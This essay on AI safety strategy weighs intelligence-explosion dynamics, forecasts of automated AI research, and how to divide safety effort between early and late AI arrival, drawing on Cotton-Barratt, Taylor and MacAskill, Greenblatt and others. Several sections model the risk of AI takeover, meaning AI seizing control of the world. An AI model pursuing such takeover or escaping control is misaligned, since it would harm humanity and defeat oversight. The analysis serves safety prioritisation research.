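Whether a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would start an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly research gets harder as AI gets better at it. A simple model gives the condition for an explosion.

Software efficiency is how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Suppose also that research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, since doubling efficiency lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

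For efficiency to double, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. But the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long.

If *r* is 1.25, each doubling needs about 1.74 times as much work as the one before but takes 0.87 times as long, so progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much work and takes 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

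If the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, take just under three years when *r* is 1.25, five years when it is 1, and about 12 years when it is 0.8. Even *r* = 3 would take about 16 months, far longer than the hours or weeks Yudkowsky imagined. But if the first doubling takes only one month, *r* = 0.8 gives the same gain in about two years, although each doubling is slower than the last. Whether the process speeds up therefore doesn't settle how dangerous it is. A company that begins with an enormous number of fast AI researchers could transform its technology before diminishing returns slowed its progress too much.

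The model also shows why an explosion need not be a foom. If *r* = 1.25 and the first doubling takes six months, a rival that starts six months late is one doubling behind at first. When the leader finishes its tenth doubling, the rival has finished seven, so the gap in efficiency has grown from twofold to eightfold. That is a serious advantage, but it is not obviously enough for the leader to outgrow the rest of the world, and the rival may be able to copy some of the leader's work.

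### What the model leaves out

AI researchers need chips to run on and chips for their experiments. Twice as many of them, with the same number of chips for experiments, may not get twice as much done. Suppose that doubling software efficiency multiplies research effort by only 1.41, the square root of two. With *r* = 1.25, each doubling then takes 1.74 ÷ 1.41, or 1.23, times as long as the last. Progress now slows down, and *r* would have to exceed 2 for it to speed up.

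Experiments also take time, and a company can't fully benefit from a better training method until it has trained a new model with it. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, went further and assumed a 25% chance that unknown steps would make it take more than six months to get from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts.

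Other omissions make the model too slow. Companies keep buying chips, which raises research effort even if software improvements alone would not sustain it. AI could also speed up the design and manufacture of chips, and Halstead shortened his slowest takeoffs to allow for this. However, *r* will probably fall as software approaches the limits of what a given chip can do.

Estimates of *r* are very uncertain. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for the research group Forethought in 2025, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of about 1.2. If *r* is spread evenly over that range on a log scale, there is about a 58% chance that it is above 1. They thought a software intelligence explosion would probably fit more than three years of progress into one year, but they gave only about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These estimates describe what happens after AI has taken over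 AI research and don't predict when that will happen. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model of Davidson's that produces superintelligence in about a year, but the model assumes that software improvements can sustain an explosion without more chips.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* also mentions economic models in which automation compresses many years of progress into months. Researchers can use such models to work out what follows from an assumption about diminishing returns, but not to determine which assumption is true.

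METR's measurement of a doubled pace doesn't determine *r* either. A company could double its pace once by giving everyone a good assistant, with each further improvement in the assistant helping less. Another company could reach the same pace and keep accelerating, and the two would look alike in October 2026. To tell them apart, we would need to know how the speed-up grows as AI improves and how much harder research is becoming.

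METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. According to TheZvi, Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't examine the part of the work most relevant to a runaway.

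Ord was still doubtful in July, when 80,000 Hours recorded *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He called self-improvement uniquely dangerous but said it "might not even work", and he thought transformative AI was probably a decade away. METR's findings should make him somewhat more confident that AI can speed up AI research, which is apparently happening. They give him much less reason to think that the process can sustain itself without people.

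### How much probability is defensible

The forecasts for 2027 need adjusting before they can be used as overall probabilities, because Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and 2026 has already brought pauses. If the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 55% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond that year, the overall chance is about 41%.

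A probability of about 20% to 60% seems defensible for AI that can do all the research at a leading company by the end of 2028. Months before METR published its assessment, one commenter on Ord's essay gave a 25% chance of full automation within two and a half years. TheZvi's estimates imply a probability near the top of the range. A figure below 10% would be hard to reconcile with the recent pace, and one above 80% would rely heavily on a few months of data from one company, most of it not public. The long record of failed predictions is a reason to avoid both extremes.

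A 25% to 50% chance of a runaway, in which progress keeps accelerating after full automation, seems reasonable given the published range for *r* and the possible shortage of chips for experiments, though nobody has measured it. If the chance of automation by the end of 2028 is 40%, and the chance of a runaway afterwards is also 40%, the chance of both is 16%.

How soon seed AI may come and whether it would run away are partly linked questions. Evidence that AI greatly speeds up research should make both an early arrival and a runaway more likely, and some early forecasts already assume that the feedback will strengthen. But the research-taste forecast gives a date of 2027 without assuming any further acceleration, so seed AI could come early without a runaway.

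Someone who gives automation by 2028 a 50% chance and a subsequent runaway a 10% chance has a much shorter timeline than someone who gives them 10% and 50%, but both think there is a 5% chance of an early seed AI that runs away.

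## How the probability of an early date should divide the effort

How much effort a person should put into preparing for an early arrival depends on how much everyone else will do as well as on its probability, so a 30% probability doesn't necessarily call for 30% of the effort. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with safety work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now.

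If AI comes soon, only people who work on safety now can prepare for it. If it comes in 50 years, many others will have had time to help, probably in a richer world where the problem gets more attention. An extra researcher is therefore a larger share of the total effort in the early case, which may outweigh its lower probability.

Cotton-Barratt left out the possibility that AI takes more than 70 years to arrive, because work done today would then matter less. He also compared work on AI safety only with other work on AI safety, so his results help with dividing effort between early and late dates but don't show whether AI safety deserves more effort than vaccines.

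### Why extra work is worth less when others are working

The argument starts from the fact that we don't know how hard the problem is. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives examples such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. In its simplified model, people solve a problem completely once their total effort reaches a fixed level, and not at all before then. Nobody knows that level, even to the nearest factor of ten.

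Suppose that making AI safe will take between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years, with a 25% chance that the amount needed falls in each of the four tenfold ranges (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). Raising the total effort from 10 researcher-years to 100 adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds another 25 points but takes ten times as much extra work.

In general, if the difficulty lies between *x* and *y*, the chance that a total effort of *z* is enough is

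ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*)

The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of effort. One more unit of work adds 1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)) to that chance, so the marginal value of work is proportional to 1/*z*. In the example, an extra researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points if the total is 100 researcher-years, and about 0.011 if the total is 1,000.

The value of an extra year of research depends on the total people will have done by the deadline. If others will put in 1,000 researcher-years before anyone needs the solution, even the first person to work on the problem adds only about a thousandth of a unit on this scale with a year of work.

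Whole research fields seem to behave similarly. In a companion piece, Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems, under which each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. He points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line while research spending has grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, although he accepts that drug research may have slowed for other reasons too.

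### Two models with opposite answers

Let *S* be the case in which AI comes soon and *L* the case in which it comes later. Cotton-Barratt's first model is

*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)

Here *v* is the expected value of one more unit of work on a case, and *p* is the probability of that case. *n* is the relevance of work done now, which is usually higher for a near problem because people can see more clearly what would help. *r* is the total work, past and future, that people will have done by the time they need a solution, with less weight for work that turns out to be less relevant. The ratio for *r* is inverted because an extra unit of work is worth less when others do more.

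He collected estimates from researchers at the institute. The median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that total effort would be ten times as large in the later case. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives 3.3, so on these estimates work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as work on later arrival, despite early arrival being much less likely.

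This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. His second model makes nearly the opposite assumption, that the total grows exponentially because work attracts more work. If people have done 1,000 researcher-years and someone adds 10, every later total is 1% larger than it would have been. That means 20 extra researcher-years if the total reaches 2,000 by an early deadline, and 500 extra if it reaches 50,000 by a late one. But each extra year is worth only one twenty-fifth as much at the larger total, so the gain is the same. The size of the future field drops out, leaving

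*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*)

where *h* is the work people have already done on a case. The median estimate was that they had done three times as much on the later case. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on later arrival was about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt deliberately built the models to err in different directions, and thought the truth lay somewhere between them. He concluded that they weakly supported more work on early arrival. He concluded more firmly that neither case is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, so an excellent opportunity in one often beats a typical opportunity in the other.

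The numbers can't support much more than that. His eight estimates of the probability ratio, made after a discussion, ranged from 0.17 to 1.7. For each of the other ratios he had only five estimates, made without discussion. They ranged from 0.5 to 3 for relevance, from 1.4 to 30 for total effort, and from 1 to 10 for past work. In the first model, combining all the lowest estimates gives 0.12 and combining all the highest gives 153. With the other ratios at their medians, lowering total effort from 10 to 1.4 reduces the result from 3.3 to 0.46, which reverses the advice.

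When estimating how much work others will do, average 1/*r* rather than *r*, because marginal value depends on 1/*r*. Suppose the later case is equally likely to attract 2 or 200 times as much work as the early case. The average of *r* is 101, but the figure to put into the model is about 4, the reciprocal of the average of 1/*r*, because an extra researcher matters most when there are few others. Someone who is unsure whether the field will keep growing should therefore be careful not to assume that others will do enough work on the later case.

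### When one case should get everything

Cotton-Barratt's models compare one extra unit of work on each case. To see when putting all effort into AI risk now is justified, we need to consider how to divide a whole budget. The following extension and its numbers are invented for illustration and are not his.

Suppose other people will put *r_S* units of effort into the early case and *r_L* into the later one, and that someone has a budget of *B* to divide between them. If she has put *x* into the early case and the rest into the later one, another unit is worth *p_S*/(*r_S* + *x*) in the early case and *p_L*/(*r_L* + *B* − *x*) in the later one. As *x* rises, the early case becomes more crowded and the later case less so. Everything should go to the early case only if it is still at least as good a choice when it already has the whole budget:

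*p_S*/(*r_S* + *B*) ≥ *p_L*/*r_L*

Suppose the early case has a 30% chance and the later case 70%, and others provide 10 units for the early case and 100 for the later one. If we spend a budget of 5 entirely on the early case, the left side is 0.3 ÷ 15, or 0.02, and the right side is 0.7 ÷ 100, or 0.007. The left side is still larger, so the whole budget should go to the early case. The same would be true if the early case had only a 14% chance.

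With a budget of 100, the left side falls to about 0.003, so putting everything into the early case is a mistake. The best split is 53 units for the early case and 47 for the later one. Adding what others provide brings the totals to 63 and 147, or 30% and 70% of the 210 units available. The simple rule of matching effort to probability is therefore correct when applied to everyone's combined effort. A person with a small budget should put it into whichever case has a total furthest below the share that matches its probability.

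In this example, spending everything on early arrival stops being the best choice once the budget exceeds about 33. A researcher or small charity can therefore be right to work only on early arrival, while a funder as large as the existing field would be wrong to do so, even if they agree on every probability. If a whole field could decide as one, with nobody outside it to prepare for late arrival, it should spend something on late arrival unless it was certain that AI would come early.

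This creates a coordination problem. Twenty donors with 5 units each have 100 units between them. Each would be right to give everything to the early case if the others did nothing new, but if all twenty do so at once, the early case ends up with 110 units instead of 63. Donors therefore have to consider both what others have already done and what they are about to do. Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk have started betting on early dates. If he is right, a newcomer who joins them may be adding to the crowded side.

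How much a bad split loses depends on how neglected the early case is. If the early case already has 10 units, spending a budget of 100 entirely on it achieves about 88% of what the best split would, while spending it all on the later case achieves 59%. If others have already provided 60 units for the early case, those figures become 59% and 97% respectively. A large funder who can't tell which situation it is in would do better to split its money. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* also recommends that a community mix work aimed at different dates, though each member can still specialise.

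### Where the assumptions fail

The illustration and both models assume logarithmic returns, and Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that much of the result depends on that assumption. Some problems don't have logarithmic returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a huge pile of rubbish in a backyard, where the cost of paying people to remove it is roughly proportional to the amount. Helping thousands of hospitals fix their computer security may be partly like this. If returns don't diminish at all, how much others do no longer matters, and the 2015 medians give only 0.22 × 1.5, or 0.33, which makes the later case worth three times as much as the early one.

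Returns can also diminish more slowly than a logarithm implies. Cotton-Barratt cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted the first-rate contributors to research fields. In mature fields, their number rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors, but in young fields it rose with the square root. These counts may be a poor measure of progress. Still, AI safety was a young field in 2015, and with square-root returns the tenfold difference in total effort counts as a factor of only about 3.2. The first model then gives 1.04, so the early case has almost no advantage.

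People who think they know how difficult the problem is should not use the logarithm either. Soares and Yudkowsky think that nothing like current techniques will make superintelligence safe. On their view, the chance that a few more years of research will be enough is tiny, and so is the value of an extra researcher if AI comes soon. The author of the Global Priorities Project piece suggested in a comment that when a problem may be impossible, people should multiply the value of working on it by the probability that it is possible. If safety is possible with a probability of 20% in the early case and 80% in the later one, the 3.3 falls to 0.83. (The models also treat success as equally valuable whenever AI arrives, which is open to dispute.)

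Thresholds can reverse the advice about who should specialise. The Global Priorities Project considers a task with one part of unknown difficulty and a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of effort, so any effort below 1,000 is certain to fail. An inspectorate for an AI treaty might be similar, since a few inspectors who can visit only one of the countries involved may achieve almost nothing. In the illustration above, suppose the early case needs at least 40 units before success is possible, and others provide 10. A donor who adds 5 then accomplishes nothing, while a funder with 100 can get past the threshold and so has the better reason to concentrate on early arrival. But a small donor rarely knows exactly where the threshold is or how much others will give, so a small contribution may still have some chance of making the difference.

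The assumption that work on the two cases is independent may be the least realistic, since work aimed at early AI might still be useful if AI came later. In the comments on *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a reader asked what work on early AI would look like and whether MIRI's research counted. Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the designs most likely to produce AI, developing ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values, though he admitted that all of these might turn out to be useless. He also proposed a systematic review of what might help if AI came soon.

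Suppose that half of each unit of work on early arrival also counts as work on later arrival, but that work on later arrival does nothing for the early case. In the illustration, even the budget of 100 should then go entirely to early arrival. This holds whenever the overlap is above about 44%. The argument for focusing a whole field on early dates is therefore much stronger if nearly half of its work will remain useful for decades.

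Some work aimed at a later date will also help if seed AI comes early. For example, a student who starts a doctorate in AI safety with 2040 in mind may still find something useful in her second year. The overlap between work for the two cases is probably high for security and low for methods tied to today's AIs, so a single figure can't determine how to divide the effort.

### What has changed since 2015

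The probability of early arrival has changed the most. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts now consider AGI about as likely to come in the 24 years to 2050 as in the 50 years after, so the ratio of early to late probability is about 1 instead of 0.22. If nothing else had changed, the first model would now give 15 and the second 3, both in favor of early arrival. Forecasters with shorter timelines would get higher figures.

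But a period of 20 years is now too long to help with many decisions. A researcher choosing between a six-month project and a doctorate needs to know how much weight to give the next three years compared with the following decade or so. That weighting depends on how much work others will do in each case.

The field has grown a lot, though estimates of its size differ. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, put the number at about 400, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated the equivalent of 600 people working full-time on technical work and another 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours says in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* that this may be an undercount because it includes only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. It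 estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, though not all of them on the danger that AI will seek power.

Counts at the AI companies differ in the same way. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a 2026 Bloomberg column in Mint, reports that the research firm Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees in total. All the companies except xAI, which didn't respond, called the estimate too low. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, whereas *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 40 technical safety researchers there.

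The growth rate is uncertain too. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fitted a rate of 21% a year for the technical field and about 30% for the rest. The technical figure is probably too low because the analysis assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025, which gave about 50 technical researchers in 2015. A reader who remembered the field then guessed at most 30, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. Growth from 30 to 600 in ten years would be about 35% a year.

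Publications have grown even faster. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which argues that AI safety neglects racial harm, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share about safety rose from 0.5% (roughly 35 papers) in 2020 to 6.4% (roughly 1,300) in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026) used a keyword search and a broader definition of safety, and found about 600 papers in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. Their share of the total rose only from 9% to 12%, because the total also grew quickly.

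These figures allow a rough update of the first model. Suppose the field has already done 4,000 researcher-years of work, has 1,100 people today and grows by 25% a year. It will have done about 8,200 researcher-years by a deadline in three years and about 125,000 by a deadline in 15 years, a ratio of about 15. If the field stops growing, the ratio is only 2.8. With a 30% chance of the early deadline and the old median of 1.5 for relevance, work on the early case is worth 9.8 times as much as work on the later one if growth continues, and 1.8 times as much if it stops. If growth stops and the chance of the early deadline is 20%, the two are worth about the same.

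The old figure for relevance may also be too low, because researchers can now test systems much like any AI that arrives within three years. A higher figure would favor the early case even more.

The second model now favors the later case more strongly than it did in 2015, at least for these shorter periods. In 2015, the median estimate was that people had done three times as much work on later AI as on early AI. Since then, most of the field has turned to existing systems. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, which usually require a working model to measure. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the active organisations classed under "agent foundations", the general theory of how agents reason and choose, had only eight people. If half of all past work would still be useful for AI in 15 years, the ratio of past work is 0.5. With a 30% chance of early arrival,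 the second model then gives 0.21, which means work on the later case is worth nearly five times as much as work on the early case.

The choice between the models therefore matters more than it did in 2015, and it depends on why the field has grown. The technical field grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly afterwards, and the growth of policy and advocacy work sped up around 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. This suggests that progress in AI brought in many of the newcomers, who might have come even if the field had done somewhat less beforehand. If so, the second model overestimates how much future work a new researcher attracts today, and the first is the better guide for most people. But the newcomers needed organisations to join and research to build on. Someone who can continue a neglected line of theory, or train people to work on AI unlike today's, may still do more good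 by preparing for a later date.

Growth in the field also lowers the value of an extra unit of work in both cases. Money could crowd the field faster than people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on society's resilience to AI. If a tenth of that went to safety research and a researcher cost $200,000 a year, it would pay 1,100 researchers for about 11 years. A donor deciding whether to put her last dollar into AI risk has to allow for pledges of this size, although a pledge isn't yet completed work.

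The social pressures on researchers may have changed as well. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suspected that fear of embarrassment kept people from preparing for early AI. If the chance of early arrival is 1%, there is a 99% chance that the work will look like a waste of time afterwards, even if it was worth doing. Today, a student who plans for AI in 2045 may be the one who fears looking foolish. Cotton-Barratt also worried, as Hanson and Ord later did, that the field could lose credibility if AI didn't arrive by a predicted date. Groups that prepare for early arrival can reduce this risk by publishing their probabilities, so that people know they always thought a later date was possible.

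## Whether effort achieves more if AI comes early or late

Cotton-Barratt's models count every success as equally valuable, whether AI comes early or late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, drops that assumption. Much of the note concerns AI takeover, in which AI seizes control of the world. Preventing a takeover is worth more if people would then use the future well, and Taylor and MacAskill think the odds of that depend on when AI arrives.

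### Three dates for automated research

They compare three cases, in which AI companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies very probably develops transformative AI first. Better software drives most of the progress that follows, which may be very fast. Governments have no binding agreements about transformative AI. People who work on AI safety are fairly rich, thanks to investments in AI companies, but they don't have time to spend most of the money well.

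By 2035, China will have a substantial chance of leading, and other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's American leaders. People will also have had a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's. By 2045, China and the United States will be about equally likely to lead. If automation comes that late, progress afterward will probably be slower than in the earlier cases, which may give safety researchers time to use large numbers of human-level AIs in their work.

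Taylor and MacAskill give two reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AI arrives later. First, AI can speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. Companies will probably automate the fastest of these processes first, so a later takeoff is more likely to depend on the slower ones. Second, if improvements in AI are hard to find, AI will take longer to arrive and improve more slowly once it does.

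The expected value of the future is *P* × *K*, where *P* is the probability that people avoid an AI takeover and *K* is the value of the future if they do. *K* is on a scale where 0 is as good as a takeover and 1 is the best future people could achieve. Research on controlling advanced AIs raises *P*, while stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup raises *K*. If *P* is 0.6 and *K* is 0.2, raising *P* by 0.01 adds 0.002, and raising *K* by 0.01 adds 0.006. Each kind of work therefore adds more value when the other problem is likely to go well.

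### What the future is worth without a takeover

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated *K* by multiplying four probabilities. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that people are very unlikely to reach one if any of four things goes wrong in the next century. The first is that fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost all the world's resources. The second is that a pandemic or a war between great powers causes extinction or does lasting damage to civilisation. The third is that too few people have values that would lead them to the right goals after careful reflection. The fourth is that people with such values settle their views too early, or fail to strike bargains with people who want something else.

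| If there is no AI takeover | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
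| Value of the future (*K*) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Each probability assumes that things have gone well in the rows above it. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to almost 0.16, so her published 0.14 looks slightly too low.)

Taylor's reasoning for the first row shows why neither an early nor a late date is best. She estimates each country's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. For 2027 she gives the United States 85% and China 10%. She puts the risk of a coup at 22% if the United States dominates, and the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China does. The total risk is about 24%, most of it from an American coup. For 2045 she puts the coup risk at only 7%, because she expects a slower takeoff and a better-prepared world, but she raises China's chance of dominating to 50%. Nearly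 all the risk then comes from China.

Dividing 0.27 by 0.21 gives 1.29. So if the two dates are equally likely, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on the 2027 case only if she could cut it by more than 1.29 points there. With MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 1.54 points. For 2045, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1.93 points with Taylor's figures and 1.58 points with MacAskill's.

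There is little evidence behind these thresholds. Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two rows of probabilities. With only the first two rows, 2035 would be 4% better than 2027 by Taylor's estimates and 6% better by MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers for the last two rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the final row. Both first expected later dates to be better because an early intelligence explosion seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds mainly when they considered China's growing influence. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 the most valuable case. They consider their conceptual point more important than the numbers.

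Small changes in the assumptions have large effects. If China's chance of dominating in 2045 were only 10% and the United States' chance were 75%, Taylor's first figure for 2045 would rise from 75% to about 90%. If the last two rows also matched her 2035 figures, 2045 would score about 0.31, the highest of the three.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that only near-best futures count. Many people would put considerable value on a future in which humanity survives and remains free of dictators, even if it falls well short of the best. If such a future is worth half as much as a near-best one, Taylor's probabilities give an expected value of about 0.47 for 2027 and 0.52 for 2035, where a near-best future is worth 1. The threshold then falls from 29% to 10%, and the value of the future hardly affects which date to choose.

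### Who should aim at which date

How much a person can reduce the risk also depends on when AI arrives. Resources for safety work could grow a lot by 2035. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year in the past, and eight years at those rates would make it two to six times as large. But by then governments and other funders will also have had longer to notice the problem. They may fix much of it themselves, leaving fewer good opportunities and less risk to remove.

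Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start immediately should aim at the early case. If AI comes in 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money. An engineer who already works on security at an AI company can reduce the risk this month, whereas a donor with several billion dollars would struggle to find enough competent people to hire before the deadline. They therefore advise funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035, when there will have been time to build organisations and there may be AIs to hire as researchers. (When to release the money is a further question.)

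For people trying to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover, they tentatively recommend dates around 2045. Such work helps only if there is no takeover, and they think a takeover is less likely if AI arrives later. Eli Lifland's earlier guesses suggest roughly how large this effect might be. In *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 60% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, 55% in the 2030s, 50% between 2040 and 2060, and 45% after that. If those catastrophes are all takeovers, *P* is 0.4 if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030 and 0.5 if it arrives between 2040 and 2060, so a given improvement in *K* is worth 25% more in the later period.

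A loss of influence could easily cancel a 25% advantage. People who care about AI safety have close ties to the leading companies today, and many work there. If a government or a Chinese company leads in 2045, the same people may struggle to get a meeting. Taylor and MacAskill recognise this and say they don't know whether improving the future would be easier or harder later. Their advice follows from the higher chance of avoiding takeover, so it holds only if the loss of influence is fairly small.

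### The case for aiming early

In his reply to Ord, Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who expected a smaller speed-up at Anthropic, gives AI a 50% chance of automating AI research within five years. He accepts much of Ord's essay but thinks that most people, or at least most of the skilled labour, should focus on short timelines, partly because of how likely he thinks they are and partly because he thinks effort achieves more if AI comes early.

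He agrees that the early case is more neglected, and adds that it is easier to target because less will have changed by then. He also thinks people reason better about a danger when it feels close and concrete. A team asked to secure a particular company's models within 18 months can list what it doesn't know and start finding out, while one asked to secure the AIs of 2045 may spend a year working out what the task involves.

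His other reason is that short timelines are riskier, and most work achieves more when the risk is higher. He says this depends on his own view of the risk, and it depends on it strongly. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, describes two opposite effects. An optimist who thinks AI will probably go well should expect most of the disasters to happen if AI comes unusually soon, so she should concentrate on early dates. A pessimist may think that early arrival is almost certainly fatal, so she should prepare for later dates, when humanity has a chance.

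Both effects follow from what Delaney calls the logistic success curve, a model in which each unit of work multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. When the chance of disaster is *d*, a small amount of work changes it in proportion to *d* × (1 − *d*), which is largest at 50% and close to zero when *d* is near 0% or 100%. An optimist who puts the risk at 20% if AI comes early and 2% if it comes late gets 0.16 and about 0.02, so work on the early case achieves eight times as much. A pessimist who puts the risks at 99% and 80% gets about 0.01 and 0.16, so work on the late case achieves 16 times as much. Lifland's estimates of 60% for the late 2020s and 55% for the 2030s give 0.24 and 0.25, so work on either case achieves about the same.

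If Lifland's figures are right, Greenblatt's argument also gains little from the simpler assumption that work removes a fixed proportion of the risk. Work on the early case would then achieve 1.09 times as much (60 ÷ 55), below Taylor's threshold of 1.29. Greenblatt's argument is therefore strongest for someone who thinks AI will probably go well unless it comes very soon. For people about as worried as Lifland, most of the extra effect needed to reach the threshold would have to come from neglectedness and easier targeting.

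Political work may achieve more if AI comes late. Delaney notes that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI may do better to plan for its successors. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord suggests that an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence may also become easier with time. Leaders now have to extrapolate to see the danger, but if progress is gradual, they will eventually be able to see it in the AIs they already have. Methods of verification also take time to invent, and he thinks many people who call verification of an AI treaty impossible have spent less than a day thinking about it. He recalls that during the Cold War, the two superpowers found they could prove they were giving up bombers by sawing them in half where spy planes could see the pieces.

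Delaney finds the case for shorter timelines a bit stronger and suggests acting on the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. That date varies widely between forecasts. It is around 2028 or 2029 on the version of Kokotajlo's distribution that Ord discusses, between 2029 and 2038 on Ord's own, and in the 2040s on the expert answers collected by the Forecasting Research Institute. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh the effects of their work across all dates. Another drawback is that a forecaster whose median moves from 2035 to 2045 would change nothing under the rule if she still gave AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030.

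### Combining leverage with probability

Leverage leaves out how likely each date is, so a case can have more leverage and still deserve less attention. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of automating all AI research by the end of 2027 and a 40% chance of doing so around 2035, with the rest spread over later dates or never. A researcher can work on a project that would cut takeover risk by 1.5 percentage points in the first case or on one that would cut it by 1 point in the second. Using Taylor's values for the future, the expected gains, measured in percentage points of the best achievable future, are:

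- 2027: 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.21 = 0.079
- 2035: 0.40 × 1.0 × 0.27 = 0.108

Without the probabilities, the early project scores 0.315 and the later one 0.27, so effort achieves about 17% more if AI comes early. The later project still scores higher once the probabilities are included, because the later case is 60% more likely.

The result changes if the chance of the early case rises above about 34%, or if the researcher could cut the early risk by slightly more than 2 points. Either is possible. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%, and described his guesses as unstable. A month of news could easily reverse the plan of a researcher near the threshold. She would probably do better to change course only when the difference is large, since switching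 takes time.

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, objects to treating the arrival of AI as a deadline at all. What matters is when people make the most important decisions about AI, and they will make some of them after AI can do all the research, such as how to use it. Greenblatt told tlevin that he would put roughly 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. This is noticeably later than his forecast for automation itself.

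The example in the post is a master's degree in public policy that runs from January 2027 to December 2028 and makes its holder 40% more effective from then until the end of 2036. The years through 2036 account for 60% of the total importance, and someone who starts work immediately is active for all of them. Someone who takes the degree misses the first 15% but gets a 40% boost on the other 45%, which is equivalent to 63%, so the degree is slightly better.

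Accounting for leverage reverses this. tlevin counts work as three times as effective in cases before 2029 as in cases in 2029–2036, and a third as effective in cases after 2036. Multiplying these weights by Greenblatt's figures and rescaling to 100% gives 44% before 2029, 24% in 2029–2032, 19% in 2033–2036 and 13% afterwards. On this basis, starting work immediately covers 87%, against the equivalent of about 60% with the degree.

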